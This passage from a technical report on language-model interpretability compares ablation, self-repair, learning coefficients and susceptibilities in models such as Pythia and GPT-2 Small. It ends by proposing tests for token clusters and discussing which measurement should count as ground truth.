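Rushing and Nanda ablated each attention head of Pythia-1B on a million tokens of the Pile. For many heads, the logit fell by less than the direct effect. They found the same in models of other sizes and families, particularly in later layers. This self-repair was usually incomplete when averaged over many tokens, but it varied widely between tokens. On some tokens it exceeded the direct effect, so ablating a helpful head improved the prediction. Head 20:14 of Pythia-410M has a large direct effect, but its direct effect on a token has no clear relation to the change in the logit when the head is ablated. A token-by-token comparison of susceptibilities with ablation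 deltas would therefore be harder to interpret in such a model than in the small transformer.

Self-repair is less of a problem for circuit discovery, which only has to decide which components matter. Rushing and Nanda point out that a few components usually matter far more than the rest, so a partial reduction in their measured effects rarely changes which ones are identified. Borderline components may still be misclassified. Rushing and Nanda also remark, without giving figures, that previous-token and induction heads don't seem to be self-repaired. If that is right, the induction circuit is unusually well suited to ablation.

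### Normalisation, erasure and copy suppression

Some self-repair happens without any later head or MLP responding. Before a model like Pythia computes the logits, an operation called LayerNorm divides the residual stream by a number $S$ proportional to its length. A head's output often points in roughly the same direction as the rest of the stream, so removing it makes the stream shorter. LayerNorm then divides by a smaller number $S'$, which enlarges everything that remains. For a head in the last layer of Pythia, whose output goes straight to the final residual stream, the change in the logit is

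$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}.$$

In an invented example, the correct logit is 15 and the head's direct effect is 0.5. If $S/S'$ is 1.02, the first term adds 0.30 and the second subtracts 0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. The 2% change in length offsets more than half of the head's direct effect.

For head 11:2 of Pythia-160M, Rushing and Nanda looked at the 2% of tokens with the largest direct effects. $S$ was greater than $S'$ on 91% of them under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and all of them under zero ablation. They roughly estimate that LayerNorm makes up for 30% of a head's direct effect on average. Elsewhere in the paper, they give 30% as LayerNorm's share of self-repair, which is a different quantity. LayerNorm also limits what one can infer from the small transformer's lack of later layers. If the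 model normalises its residual stream before computing logits, ablating a layer-1 head can still change the contributions of all the others.

Self-repair can also occur because later components normally cancel part of a head's contribution. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Ablating the head removes both contributions, so the logit falls by only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure, and found that a small number of neurons often account for much of it. In Llama-7B, a single neuron compensated for at least a tenth of the direct effect of head 30:8 in over 40% of the cases they examined. The neurons involved differ between prompts, so it is difficult to identify them once and hold them fixed in every later experiment.

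Attention heads can also cancel the contributions of earlier layers. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Copy Suppression* for head 10.7 of GPT-2 Small. After "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again. The head attends to the earlier "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely. When they removed everything the head does except this copy suppression, 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions across ordinary web text remained.

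This behaviour leads to self-repair because a head that suppresses copies has nothing to suppress once the copying heads are gone. When McDougall and colleagues ablated the three main name movers, two copy-suppressing heads, 10:7 and 11:10, accounted for 39% of the self-repair. The backup heads, by contrast, have no large negative effect in the intact network but begin to contribute to the correct answer after the ablation.

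Rushing and Nanda suggest that several heads may be able to do the same job, and that the first to do it leaves a signal that the job is done. They support this by noting that backup heads start copying names when given the residual stream that the regular name movers normally read. The explanation is still speculative, and they acknowledge evidence against it, such as circuits whose steps depend on particular heads.

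### Alternative sets of heads in Llama 3

More recent work also suggests that a head's importance depends on which other heads are present. In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) studied four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They multiplied each head's output by a gate between 0 and 1 and fitted all the gates together so that the model predicted well on a task. In one version, the fitting also pushed the gates towards 0, so that only the gates of heads the remaining network needed would stay open.

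If either of two heads is sufficient, this procedure can close one gate and keep the other open, and which gate it closes may depend on chance. Nam and colleagues repeated the fitting from ten random seeds. On syntax tasks, between 68% and 73% of a model's heads counted as helpful in at least one run, but no more than 1.5% did so in all ten. For mathematics, 18% to 38% were helpful in every run. They conclude that the models contain several different sets of heads, each sufficient for the task.

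Some of the variation could come from the fitting procedure, and the experiment doesn't measure self-repair directly. Still, it gives a reason not to treat a head's single-ablation score as a fixed property. Nam and colleagues did not estimate learning coefficients or susceptibilities, so we can't tell from their results whether those measures would have detected the alternatives.

### Self-repair under changes to the weights

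Self-repair can affect developmental measures too. Any change to a component's weights is equivalent to a patch of its output, so later layers can respond to it as they do to an ablation. If a later neuron cancels 70% of any change in a head's contribution, a small change to the head's weights moves the logit only 30% as far as it would without that neuron. Curvature depends on the square of this movement, so it is only 9% as large.

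Whether small changes trigger the same repair as a full ablation depends on the mechanism. A backup head might stay inactive until the signal from the name movers is almost gone. Small weight changes would not activate it, so a name mover could have a high learning coefficient but a small ablation effect. The learning coefficient would then be the better guide, and the disagreement would be a reason to look for a backup. LayerNorm may also contribute less to repair under small weight changes, because a random change is unlikely to shorten the residual stream as consistently as removing a head's whole output does. The name movers of GPT-2 Small would be a good place to test these predictions.

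### Three redundant pairs

Components can also be redundant without any of them responding when another is removed. Some small examples show that whether weight-based measures detect this kind of redundancy depends on the shape of the loss function.

Ji and colleagues consider two weights whose displacements from their trained values are $u$ and $v$, with a loss of $(u+v)^2$. Each weight on its own has a learning coefficient of 1/2. A rise in one weight can cancel a fall in the other, so the region where the loss is below $\epsilon$ is a strip whose width shrinks as $\epsilon^{1/2}$. The pair therefore also has a coefficient of 1/2. Each weight's coefficient correctly shows that the weight is constrained, but adding the two counts the same constraint twice.

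If both weights have the trained value 1, zeroing one raises the loss by 1 and zeroing both raises it by 4. Both methods detect both weights, but the loss increases from the single ablations add up to less than the increase from the joint ablation, while the single coefficients add up to more than the joint coefficient.

In the second example, invented for this report, two heads each supply one unit of a signal $s$, and the loss is $\max(0,1-s)^2$. Ablating either head leaves $s=1$ and keeps the loss at zero, but ablating both raises it to 1. Small changes to the weights of either head, or of both together, keep $s$ close to 2, where the loss is zero, so the learning coefficients are zero for each head and for the pair. Susceptibilities are also zero for samples in this flat region, because the component's loss does not vary there.

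Here single ablations and developmental measures agree because both fail to detect the heads, so their agreement is not evidence that the heads are unimportant.

Real prediction losses are rarely exactly flat, but they come close when the network is confident. Suppose only two tokens are possible and each of two heads adds 5 to the logit gap in favour of the correct one. The loss is 0.00005 with both heads, 0.007 with one, and 0.69 with neither. Ablating both heads together raises the loss by about fifty times as much as the two single ablations combined. Measuring the logit gap instead of the loss would avoid this particular problem, since each ablation lowers the gap by 5.

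Ji and colleagues also give an example in which a group coefficient detects the pair. The output is $a+b-ab$, with both weights trained to 1. Setting either weight to zero leaves the output at 1, but setting both to zero reduces it to 0. If the weights move from 1 by $u$ and $v$, the squared error is $u^2v^2$, which is zero if only one weight moves. The coefficient is 0 for each weight alone and 1/2 for the pair.

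| Example | Loss after ablating one | Loss after ablating both | Coefficient of one | Coefficient of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(u+v)^2$ | 1 | 4 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| $\max(0,1-s)^2$ at $s=2$ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Squared error of $a+b-ab$ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |

Ordinary curvature does not detect the pair in the last row because all second derivatives of $u^2v^2$ are zero at the trained weights. A finite-temperature estimate that behaves like a Fisher trace would not detect it either.

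### The layer-0 heads of Pythia-1B

Ji and colleagues tested these ideas on the eight layer-0 heads in their bracket-matching circuit. They zero-ablated each head separately and then all eight together, and measured how far the logit gap fell. Helpful and harmful heads can cancel in the signed sum of the single-head effects, but not in the absolute sum.

| Training step | All eight ablated | Signed sum of single ablations | Absolute sum of single ablations |
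|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −0.15 | −0.27 | 0.39 |
| 8,000 | 1.38 | −0.08 | 0.57 |
| 27,000 | 2.38 | −0.06 | 0.61 |
| 32,000 | 2.80 | 0.08 | 0.46 |
| 64,000 | 2.79 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| 143,000 | 1.56 | 1.33 | 1.33 |

At step 32,000, the normal gap is about 3.55, and ablating the heads together removes roughly four fifths of it. A researcher who ablated them one at a time would find an average effect of 0.06 and might well leave them all out of the circuit. By the end of training, the joint effect is only slightly larger than the sum of the single effects, although the normal gap has barely changed. The model seems to use these heads differently by then, without much change in its final performance.

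The confident-prediction example cannot explain the difference at step 32,000, because the logit gap is computed before the softmax. The eight heads also run in parallel, so none of them can respond to the removal of another. Later layers must either respond to the ablation or get similar information from the remaining heads.

The Fisher traces follow the single ablations better than the joint one. Between successive checkpoints, changes in the sum of the eight traces have a rank correlation of 0.71 with changes in the summed effects of the single ablations, but only 0.03 with changes in the joint effect. However, the 0.71 measures an ablation's effect by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and the 0.03 measures it by the logit gap. With the logit gap, the correlation for the single ablations is only 0.22, and its 95% interval (0.06 to 0.40) overlaps the interval for the joint ablation (−0.15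 to 0.20). Ji and colleagues give no figure for the joint ablation measured by divergence, which would be the fairest comparison.

Computing the Fisher trace for the whole group would not help, because it equals the sum of the eight heads' traces however much the heads overlap. The trace leaves out the entries of the Fisher matrix that link one head to another.

The joint learning coefficient does include those entries. Ji and colleagues varied the weights of all eight heads at once and compared the result with the sum of eight separate estimates:

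| Training step | Joint estimate | Sum of single estimates | Joint estimate below the sum by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 1.07 | 1.09 | 1.7% |
| 32,000 | 1.80 | 1.84 | 2.1% |
| 143,000 | 3.90 | 4.14 | 5.8% |

Only the last difference is clearly larger than the sampling error. The joint estimate is below the sum, as predicted, but it can never exceed the sum for a quadratic loss, so the direction of the difference is weak evidence. On natural text with brackets, the difference is less than 0.7% at all three checkpoints.

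The shortfall is also largest at the end of training, when the ablation effects are nearly additive, which is the opposite of what one might expect. It is 2.1% at step 32,000, when the effect of the joint ablation is six times the absolute sum of the single-ablation effects.

The sampler's settings can explain much of this. Consider two heads that share a single constrained direction, as in the $(u+v)^2$ example. Let the curvature for each head be $\kappa$ and let $t = n\beta/\gamma$, as before. The sum of the two separate estimates and the joint estimate are then

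$$\frac{t\kappa}{1+t\kappa} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{t\kappa}{1+2t\kappa}.$$

With $t\kappa = 1{,}000$, the joint estimate is 50% below the sum, which is the correct answer for two completely redundant heads. With $t\kappa = 0.01$, it is only 1% below. The estimates for Pythia-1B, at $t=10$, are closer to the second case, so a shortfall of 5.8% does not mean that only 5.8% of the constraints overlap.

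In this range, the percentage shortfall also grows in proportion to the curvature, even if the overlap stays the same. Between step 32,000 and the end of training, the sum of the estimates rises from 1.84 to 4.14. If every curvature grew by the same factor, the shortfall would rise from 2.1% to about 4.8% without any increase in redundancy. The difference at the end is therefore evidence that the heads share some constraints, but not that they became more redundant.

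### Testing groups of heads

The most direct remedy is to ablate heads together, but there are too many combinations to try. The small transformer's 16 heads form 120 pairs, and Pythia-1B's 144 components form 10,296. Even ablating every pair might not reveal a group of eight in which any two are dispensable.

Developmental measures could help to choose the groups, since heads with similar susceptibilities or learning coefficient curves are natural candidates for joint ablation. In Pythia-1B, all eight layer-0 heads rank among the top 23 components by SGLD estimate at the end of training, although those chains had moved far outside the region where predictions are preserved. By that point, ablating the heads one at a time also has noticeable effects. A more convincing test would check whether the same heads rank highly at step 32,000, when ablating them individually has little effect.

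Researchers should then estimate the coefficient of the whole group as well as those of its members, at several values of $t$. If the group's coefficient is less than the sum of its members' coefficients, and the shortfall grows towards a large fraction of that sum as $t$ increases, this would suggest shared constraints. A single estimate at small $t$ is little evidence. It would also help to ablate one head and then estimate the coefficient of its suspected substitute. In the $a+b-ab$ example, the coefficient of $b$ is zero in the intact network but 1/2 once $a$ is set to zero, because the output then depends entirely on $b$. Joint ablation is still necessary, because in the example with surplus signal even the group's coefficient is zero.

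Choosing the replacement value takes as much care for groups of heads as for single heads. Rushing and Nanda recommend either avoiding zero ablation, because it changes the length of the residual stream most, or holding the LayerNorm factor fixed during the ablation. They also suggest path patching. Comparing the results with the head's direct effect shows how much repair occurs.

The effect of ablating the layer-0 heads depends strongly on what replaces their outputs. In a separate experiment on the final model, zeroing all eight heads lowered the logit gap on artificial bracket strings by 1.78, while replacing each head's output with its average at the same position in the text lowered it by only 0.14. On natural text with brackets, zeroing lowered the gap by 2.28 and averaging by 1.69. On the artificial strings, therefore, most of the effect of zeroing comes from removing output that hardly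 depends on which brackets the string contains.

The large joint effect at step 32,000 therefore has two possible explanations. The heads may redundantly encode information about each string, or later layers may simply need the constant part of the heads' combined output. Ji and colleagues' published figures for that checkpoint all come from zero ablation, so the obvious next step would be to repeat the joint ablation there with position averages.

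## Token groups for which no circuit is known

Susceptibilities recovered the induction circuit in the small transformer, but researchers already knew which heads belonged to it. Most of the token groups that susceptibilities produce have no known circuit for comparison. Researchers have mainly judged these groups by whether the tokens have something recognisable in common. This is a weak test, because text has many regularities, and many ways of sorting tokens would produce groups that a person can name.

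### Clustering tokens in Pythia-14M

The largest set of such groups comes from *Towards Spectroscopy*, which Gordon and colleagues presented at ICML in 2026. They computed per-token susceptibilities in Pythia-14M for 780,000 tokens in context, 60,000 from each of 13 parts of the Pile. Each token has 32 susceptibilities, one per model component. They call the components attention heads, but Pythia-14M has only 24 heads, so the other eight are presumably its six MLPs, its embedding and its unembedding.

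The clustering has five steps:

1. Standardise each component's values, then subtract from each token its average over the components. This removes most of the pattern that all components share.
2. Link each token to its 45 nearest neighbours, with heavier links between closer tokens.
3. Start at a random token and follow the links at random, returning to the start with a probability of 0.1% at each step. Rank the tokens by how often the walk visits them.
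4. Cut the ranking where the tokens above the cut have the lowest conductance. This is the share of a set's links, by weight, that lead outside the set.
5. Keep the set if it has at least 20 tokens but no more than 99% of those the walk reached. Then start again from a token that no earlier round has covered, until almost none are left.

The upper limit in step 5 discards walks that merely spread through the dense middle of the data. The procedure found 510 clusters with an average of 976 tokens each. If the clusters don't overlap, they cover about 64% of the sample.

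Some clusters separate different uses of the same token. An asterisk that means multiplication is in a different cluster from one that marks italics, and an opening parenthesis in "f(x)" is in a different cluster from one in "(a)" before a multiple-choice option. Other clusters combine different tokens with the same role, such as "will", "must" and "should" after a subject. A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, labelled the clusters, and Gordon and colleagues reviewed the labels by hand. They also read 30 examples from each of twelve clusters, some picked at random and others as illustrations. In seven clusters, more than 90% of the examples fitted the label, and in only one cluster the share was below 75%.

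The clusters persist in larger Pythia models. Gordon and colleagues recomputed the links from the susceptibilities of models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. The clusters' conductance, the share of their links that lead outside the cluster, was well below 1, while that of random token sets was about 1. But in a random set of 976 tokens out of 780,000, only about one link in 800 would stay inside the set, so its conductance would be close to 1 whatever the susceptibilities measured. A set containing only commas would be a stricter control.

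The more informative control replaces the local posterior with Gaussian noise around the trained weights, so the loss has no influence on which weights are sampled. The same procedure still finds 288 clusters, more than half as many as with the original susceptibilities. These clusters are smaller and contain less varied tokens. Opening and closing quotation marks, which the original susceptibilities separate, no longer form separate clusters. The number of clusters is therefore weak evidence of structure in the network, and distinctions between uses of the same token are better evidence.

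### Matches with sparse autoencoder features

Gordon and colleagues also compared the clusters with the features of sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to describe a model's activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary. Researchers hope that each feature corresponds to one recognisable pattern. Gordon and colleagues had no sparse autoencoders for Pythia-14M, so they used autoencoders for three layers of Pythia-70M, with 32,768 features each.

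They ran Pythia-70M on up to 30 examples from each cluster, each with about 60 tokens of surrounding text. They counted a feature as active on the cluster's token if its activation there was at least 0.1 and at least as high as 90% of its activations in that text. A feature matched the cluster if it was active in at least 80% of the examples. Of the 510 clusters, 259 (50.8%) had a match.

As a baseline, *Towards Spectroscopy* reports how often each matching feature was active on tokens from 20 other clusters. The figure was almost always below 5%. For instance, one feature is active on 93.3% of the examples in a cluster of opening parentheses after function names, and on 4.3% of the tokens from other clusters. This rules out features that are active nearly everywhere, but it does not show how often some feature would match a group of tokens chosen without susceptibilities. The paper does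 not report that chance rate.

The rate of chance matches could be high for clusters whose tokens are spelled alike. Gordon and colleagues measure the feature's activation at the token's own position, where Pythia-70M has already received the token as input. But a susceptibility concerns how a model predicts the token from the text before it. A feature that responds to every equals sign would therefore match a cluster of equals signs, regardless of how either model predicts them.

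The paper's tables suggest that spelling matters. Of the 18 clusters the paper lists as more abstract, mostly because they combine different tokens with a shared role, only three have a match. Spelling is not the whole explanation, though. Parentheses after function names and parentheses before multiple-choice options match two different features, while a single feature in layer 3 is the listed match for the LaTeX command `usepackage`, the variable "v" after "Let", and a separator in Enron email addresses. A match doesn't establish that the feature and the cluster represent the same pattern.

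An unmatched cluster is just as hard to interpret. Gordon and colleagues point out that each token belongs to one cluster but can activate several features, so the autoencoder may represent it with a different pattern. The autoencoder may also split a varied cluster among several features, none of which reaches the 80% needed for a match. The larger model may process the tokens differently, or the autoencoder may have missed a real pattern. Some unmatched clusters could also be artefacts. The match rate alone doesn't show which explanation is correct, so an unmatched cluster shouldn't be counted as a discovery or a failure until someone tests it.

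### Grouping without a shared mechanism

Tokens can have similar susceptibilities for reasons unrelated to a shared circuit. Predictions of the same next token use the same row of the unembedding matrix, so a weight change that lowers its logit in one context will often lower it in others. Tokens the network predicts confidently may respond to damage differently than tokens it predicts badly, whatever the text is about. Frequency also matters, because common kinds of token make up much of the overall loss, and a susceptibility measures how a token's loss varies with that overall loss.

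Gordon and colleagues offer a theoretical reason to expect more meaningful groups. They treat the probabilities of each next token in each context as a large matrix and decompose it into modes, which pair patterns of contexts with patterns of continuations. The vector of a token's susceptibilities can then be written as

$$\chi_{xy} = \sum_{\alpha,\beta} s_{\alpha\beta}(xy)\,\chi_{\alpha\beta} - \bar\chi.$$

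The number $s_{\alpha\beta}(xy)$ measures how strongly context pattern $\alpha$ and continuation pattern $\beta$ are involved when $y$ follows $x$, and depends only on the data. The vector $\chi_{\alpha\beta}$ is the network's response to that pair of patterns, and $\bar\chi$ is the same for every token. If two tokens follow their contexts for similar reasons, they have similar values of $s$ and similar susceptibilities.

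Tokens with similar susceptibilities need not involve similar patterns, because text contains far more than 32 patterns and quite different combinations of them can produce nearly the same 32 susceptibilities. The equation is a change of coordinates, so it would hold for any other orthonormal set of patterns. It links clusters to these particular patterns only if each token involves just a few of them. Checking whether that is true would require the true probabilities of text, which nobody knows.

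A cluster does not show how the network predicts its tokens, even if they all follow their contexts for the same reason. A description such as "months and seasons" leaves open which heads gather the relevant information, where they get it and what later components do with it.

### The spacing fin

In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang and colleagues mapped the small transformer's susceptibilities with UMAP and found a group of spaces, newlines and tabs sticking out from the main body. They call this group the spacing fin. Its tokens follow other spacing tokens, and the number of spacing tokens before them tends to increase towards the edge of the fin, sometimes reaching several hundred. Wang and colleagues suggest that the network has developed structure for telling spacing tokens apart and counting them.

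The evidence that the fin exists is fairly good. It appears in all four training runs, although in only two of them do its tokens separate from the main body and later rejoin it. The average susceptibilities of the heads also shift as the number of preceding spacing tokens rises, so the ordering doesn't depend on UMAP. The fin is not visible in the first three principal components, so it must depend on components that each account for less than 1% of the variance.

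The evidence for counting is weaker, because the length of a run of spaces may also affect how confidently the network predicts another space, and Wang and colleagues do not compare long and short runs with the same loss. They say that they lack a complete mechanistic explanation and that no small set of heads obviously produces the fin. They expect the tokenizer to matter, since it splits long runs into many tokens. The Pythia tokenizer has single tokens for runs of up to 24 spaces, so such a fin might not form in Pythia models.

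One could test whether a network counts spaces by using code in which every line is indented by eight spaces. If the network counts, rather than only recognising long runs, it should predict that the run ends after the eighth space. Heads that attend to the previous line could also produce this prediction, so the test would need ablations of the heads involved.

In an appendix to *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet replaced runs of spaces in the training data with single spaces, and the retrained network had no coherent fin. For another network, they replaced half of the closing curly brackets in the training data with runs of 1 to 50 brackets. A similar fin of delimiters formed, ordered by how many delimiters came before each one. These experiments show that long runs in the data produce the fin, but not that the network counts, because any sensitivity to the length of a run could have the same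 effect.

### Five tests and their controls

A more complete check would combine several kinds of evidence:

| Test | Procedure | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Stability | Repeat the sampling, clustering and training with new random seeds | The same repeats with Gaussian noise in place of the local posterior |
| Cohesion | Measure the group's conductance | Random token sets matched for next token, source, frequency and loss |
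| Ablation | Remove the heads that the group singles out and measure the loss on held-out tokens of the same kind | Other sets of heads of the same size; matched tokens outside the group |
| Patching | Swap activations between two texts that differ only in what the description says should matter | Pairs of texts that differ in an irrelevant word |
| Retraining | Give the group's tokens more or less weight | The same change of weight for matched tokens, and for tokens selected by a simple text rule |

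The stability and cohesion tests check whether a group is more than noise or similar spelling. They take little compute if the model's susceptibilities have already been computed, and they should come first, since a group that breaks up in a second sampling run isn't worth the other experiments. A stable group can still lack a mechanism, because tokens grouped by similar spelling or loss would also stay together across runs.

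Ablation tests whether the model's predictions depend on particular heads, and it must be run on tokens that weren't used to choose those heads. Patching tests what information the heads carry. It is also the best check on the description, because a researcher has to turn the description into pairs of texts and predict how patching will change the output.

### What retraining tests

Researchers have carried out some of these tests in part. Gordon and colleagues compared their clusters' conductance with that of random token sets, and Wang and colleagues looked for the spacing fin in four training runs. Wang and Murfet retrained networks, using susceptibilities to decide how to reweight the data. None of them ablated heads or patched activations to test a token group. *Patterning* starts from the linear relation

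$$d\mu = \chi\,dh,$$

where $dh$ is a small change in the weight of each token in the training data, and $d\mu$ is the resulting change in the components' expected losses. For a desired change $d\mu$, the smallest change of data that produces it is

$$dh = \chi^{+}d\mu,$$

where $\chi^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of the response matrix. To strengthen one principal component, this formula reweights tokens in proportion to their scores on it.

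The retraining experiment on the induction circuit, described earlier, applied this formula to the second component. Multiplying the loss on induction tokens by 2 or 4 made induction heads form sooner, and multiplying it by 0 almost entirely kept them from forming. The susceptibilities to induction patterns were about ten times smaller with a multiplier of 0 than with the ordinary weighting.

The second component's share of the variance, measured in one network per setting, was 0.98% with a multiplier of 0, 2.96% with the ordinary weighting, 2.88% with a multiplier of 2 and 2.16% with a multiplier of 4. Networks with a multiplier of 4 often had the most induction heads, so this share is a poor measure of how strong the circuit is. All the altered weightings raised the loss on the original data. Computing the susceptibilities for the experiment took about 500 times as much computation as training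 the network once.

Weaker structures require larger changes in the data to produce the same change in $\mu$. In the original network, the second component accounts for 2.24% of the variance and the fourth for 0.33%. The strengths are proportional to the square roots of these shares, so by the pseudoinverse formula the fourth component would require a data change about 2.6 times as large as the second would. The linear relation might no longer hold for a change of that size.

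In a second experiment, small transformers learned to classify sequences of parentheses as correctly nested or not. The training data left out sequences with equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses in the wrong order, such as `)(`. A network could therefore classify the training data perfectly either by checking the nesting or by only comparing the two counts. Testing a network on the omitted sequences shows which rule it learned, because only a network that checks nesting rejects them.

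Wang and Murfet computed susceptibilities for networks that had learned either rule, looked for sequences on which the two kinds differed most, and generated more sequences like these. They then trained 100 networks on each version of the data:

| Training data | Average accuracy on the omitted sequences |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 |
| More sequences that are nested except for two extra closing parentheses | 0.004 |
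| More sequences with nearly equal counts that spend at least as many steps with an excess of closing parentheses as with an excess of opening ones | 0.497 |

Both changes moved the networks in the intended direction, but only one did so for the predicted reason. As intended, the nearly nested sequences raised the learning coefficient of networks that check nesting and hardly changed that of networks that compare counts. The sequences with nearly equal counts were supposed to raise the coefficient of networks that compare counts, but they lowered it for both kinds, and by more for networks that check nesting. Wang and Murfet suggest that the data change may have been too large for the linear approximation.

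Retraining tests whether changing the data changes what the network learns, so it doesn't replace ablation or patching. If networks trained without repeated sequences have no induction heads, those sequences are needed for the heads to form. But that result does not show that a particular head finds the first "Captain Voss" and copies "Voss" when the network reads the second "Captain". Testing that claim requires keeping the weights fixed and changing the activations on that text.

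### A proposed experiment on HTML closing tags

The experiment proposed here has not yet been run. Cluster 217 in Pythia-14M contains 204 tokens and has no matching autoencoder feature. Its label describes the names inside HTML closing tags, such as `a` in `</a>` or `td` in `</td>`. Some heads may find the tag that is still open and copy its name. Spelling may also explain part of the grouping, because one of the examples printed for the cluster comes from the citation code "[@b14]", where "b" isn't an HTML tag but is spelled like the tag for bold text.

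The experiment should begin by checking that Pythia-14M can predict closing tags in new web pages. If it can't, there is no working mechanism to find. The other steps follow the sequence above:

1. **Stability.** Split the sampling chains into two halves, cluster the tokens from each half several times, and measure how many of the 204 tokens stay together. Repeat this in versions of Pythia-14M trained from other random seeds, and with Gaussian noise. Two random sets of 204 tokens would share only 0.05 tokens on average, so an overlap above that level means little by itself.
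2. **Cohesion.** Compare the cluster with tokens of the same spelling in opening tags, taken from the same kind of web page and matched for frequency and loss. If sets that mix opening and closing tags have equally low conductance, the description is too specific.
3. **Ablation.** Use half of the cluster's tokens to choose the three heads whose susceptibilities differ most from those for the matched tokens. Mean-ablate all three together, in case they can replace one another, and measure the loss on closing tags from new pages. Subtract the rise in loss on matched opening tags. If the losses rise by 0.6 and 0.2, for example, the selective harm is 0.4.
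4. **Patching.** Use pairs such as `<b>word</` and `<i>word</`, which should continue with `b` and `i`. Patching the chosen heads from one text into the other should move the prediction towards the other tag. As a control, change only the word between the tags.
5. **Retraining.** Continue training from a saved checkpoint with twice the usual weight on closing-tag names, and separately with twice the weight on the matched tokens.

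The ablation control can be exact in Pythia-14M because its 24 heads form only 2,024 sets of three, and a researcher could ablate every set. If choosing heads by their susceptibilities were no better than choosing at random, the chosen set would be among the 101 whose ablation is most selectively harmful only about 5% of the time.

The patching test should also include nested tags, because ordinary induction could explain many correct predictions. After `<b><i>word</i></`, the right answer is `b`, but a head that repeats whatever followed the previous `</` would predict `i`. If the model gets simple tags right and nested ones wrong, the cluster may only be a special case of copying. If it gets both right, patching the outer tag's name should change its prediction on the nested text.

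It is better to continue training from a checkpoint than to start again, because a new network may put the same function in different heads. The susceptibilities predict how the extra weight on closing tags will change each component's expected loss under the local posterior. Sampling again after a short period of training would show whether the components with the largest predicted changes changed most, and whether they changed more than in the model trained with extra weight on the matched tokens.

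## Which measurement should count as ground truth

The proposed experiment on HTML closing tags combines ablation, patching and retraining because researchers don't agree on which of them should count as ground truth. This disagreement matters when results conflict, as they do for head 1:4 of the small transformer. Its susceptibilities suggest that it suppresses repeated token pairs, but ablating it shows no such effect. One could trust the ablation, the susceptibilities, or trust neither until someone has tested both methods on networks whose workings are already known.

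### The case for interventions

If a head copies a name to the output, then removing the head or making it read a different name should change the output. An experiment that makes either change tests the claim directly. A correlation is weaker evidence, because two quantities can move together when both depend on a third. Ji and colleagues accept that this limitation applies to their own measurements. Researchers can measure curvature automatically for every component and checkpoint, but they can't identify which computation has changed from curvature alone.

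However, this argument does not favor ablation over other interventions. Changing a head's weights is also an intervention, and it has the same effect as patching the head's output. The argument shows that we have to change the head, but not how much to change it or what to put in its place.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, measured how much these choices matter. They studied faithfulness, the extent to which a circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour when everything outside it is ablated. One of their cases was the circuit that identifies the indirect object in GPT-2 Small, where the measure is

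$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\text{logit difference with only the circuit intact}}{\text{logit difference of the full model}} \times 100\%,$$

and the logit difference is the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one. The circuit's discoverers had reported 87%. They replaced outputs outside the circuit with averages over similar prompts that contain three different names. Miller and colleagues varied the details:

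| Change to the method | Effect on faithfulness |
|---|---|
| Ablate connections between components instead of whole components | Much higher |
| Replace outputs with those from one other prompt instead of an average | Lower |
| Ablate at every token position, including those the circuit uses | Lower |
| Average over more prompts | Higher |
| Compute a percentage for each prompt, then average the percentages | Much higher |

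Some combinations gave scores above 100% and others below 0%. The version closest to the discoverers' hypothesis, which ablates connections at specific positions, had a median score well over 100%.

The order of averaging can change the score. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Averaging the logit differences first gives 2.5 for both, so the circuit scores 100%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. A percentage also becomes very large when the full model's logit difference is close to zero, which may explain why a few prompts scored tens of thousands of percent.

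Miller and colleagues conclude that the choice of ablation method partly defines the task. When a model must complete a prompt with the correct name, averages over similar prompts preserve the information that the next word should be a name, so mean ablation tests only how the model chooses between names. Zero ablation also tests how the model comes to predict a name at all, so the two methods can identify different circuits without either being wrong.

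Ablated networks may also behave in ways that normal networks don't, and not only under zero ablation. Even if each component's output occurs in practice, the combination may not occur for any text. The same behaviour may also have more than one explanation. Nam and colleagues found several sets of heads in Llama 3 models that were each sufficient for a task, so a grouping of heads that doesn't match one published circuit isn't necessarily wrong.

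None of this makes an individual ablation result unreliable. If replacing a head's output with its average raises the loss on a token by 0.4, then the prediction depends on that output in that sense, whatever the head's susceptibility is. The uncertainty arises when a researcher generalizes from this result to what the head does.

### The case for responses

Baker and colleagues instead take the view from condensed matter physics that a system's internal structure is what causes the patterns in its responses to outside perturbations. Physicists can work out how the atoms in a crystal are arranged from the way it scatters X-rays, without removing atoms one by one to confirm the result. If a change in the data is a suitable perturbation for a neural network, susceptibilities don't need confirmation from ablation either.

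Wang and colleagues hypothesize more broadly that the structure of the data, the geometry of the loss, the course of training and the network's computations all correspond to one another. They hope that following a network's development may eventually replace detailed analysis of each head.

One difficulty is that a definition can't be tested. Baker and colleagues define a network's internal structure, to first order, as the linear-algebraic structure of its response matrix. If the estimates are accurate, a strong second component therefore counts as structure in the network by definition. But the definition doesn't establish that this component is the induction circuit. Researchers used attention patterns and ablations to learn what the circuit's five heads do, and without that evidence the component would be a group of heads with no known function.

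The definition also leaves the researcher to choose which weights form a component, which quantity to track and which data to add. These choices play much the same role as the replacement value in an ablation. For example, tracking the loss on one token instead of the overall loss brings back the token's gradient, which can reverse the order of two tokens. The scale of a data shift is also arbitrary, so Baker and colleagues advise against reading too much into the relative sizes of susceptibilities to different shifts.

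The estimates depend on the sampler. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026), which applies the method to models of granular materials, chose its sampler settings mainly by looking at plots of the loss during sampling, to find one group of settings that gave stable sampling at every checkpoint. A stable plot rules out a diverging chain, but a chain can also be stable far from the trained weights, where the network makes different predictions.

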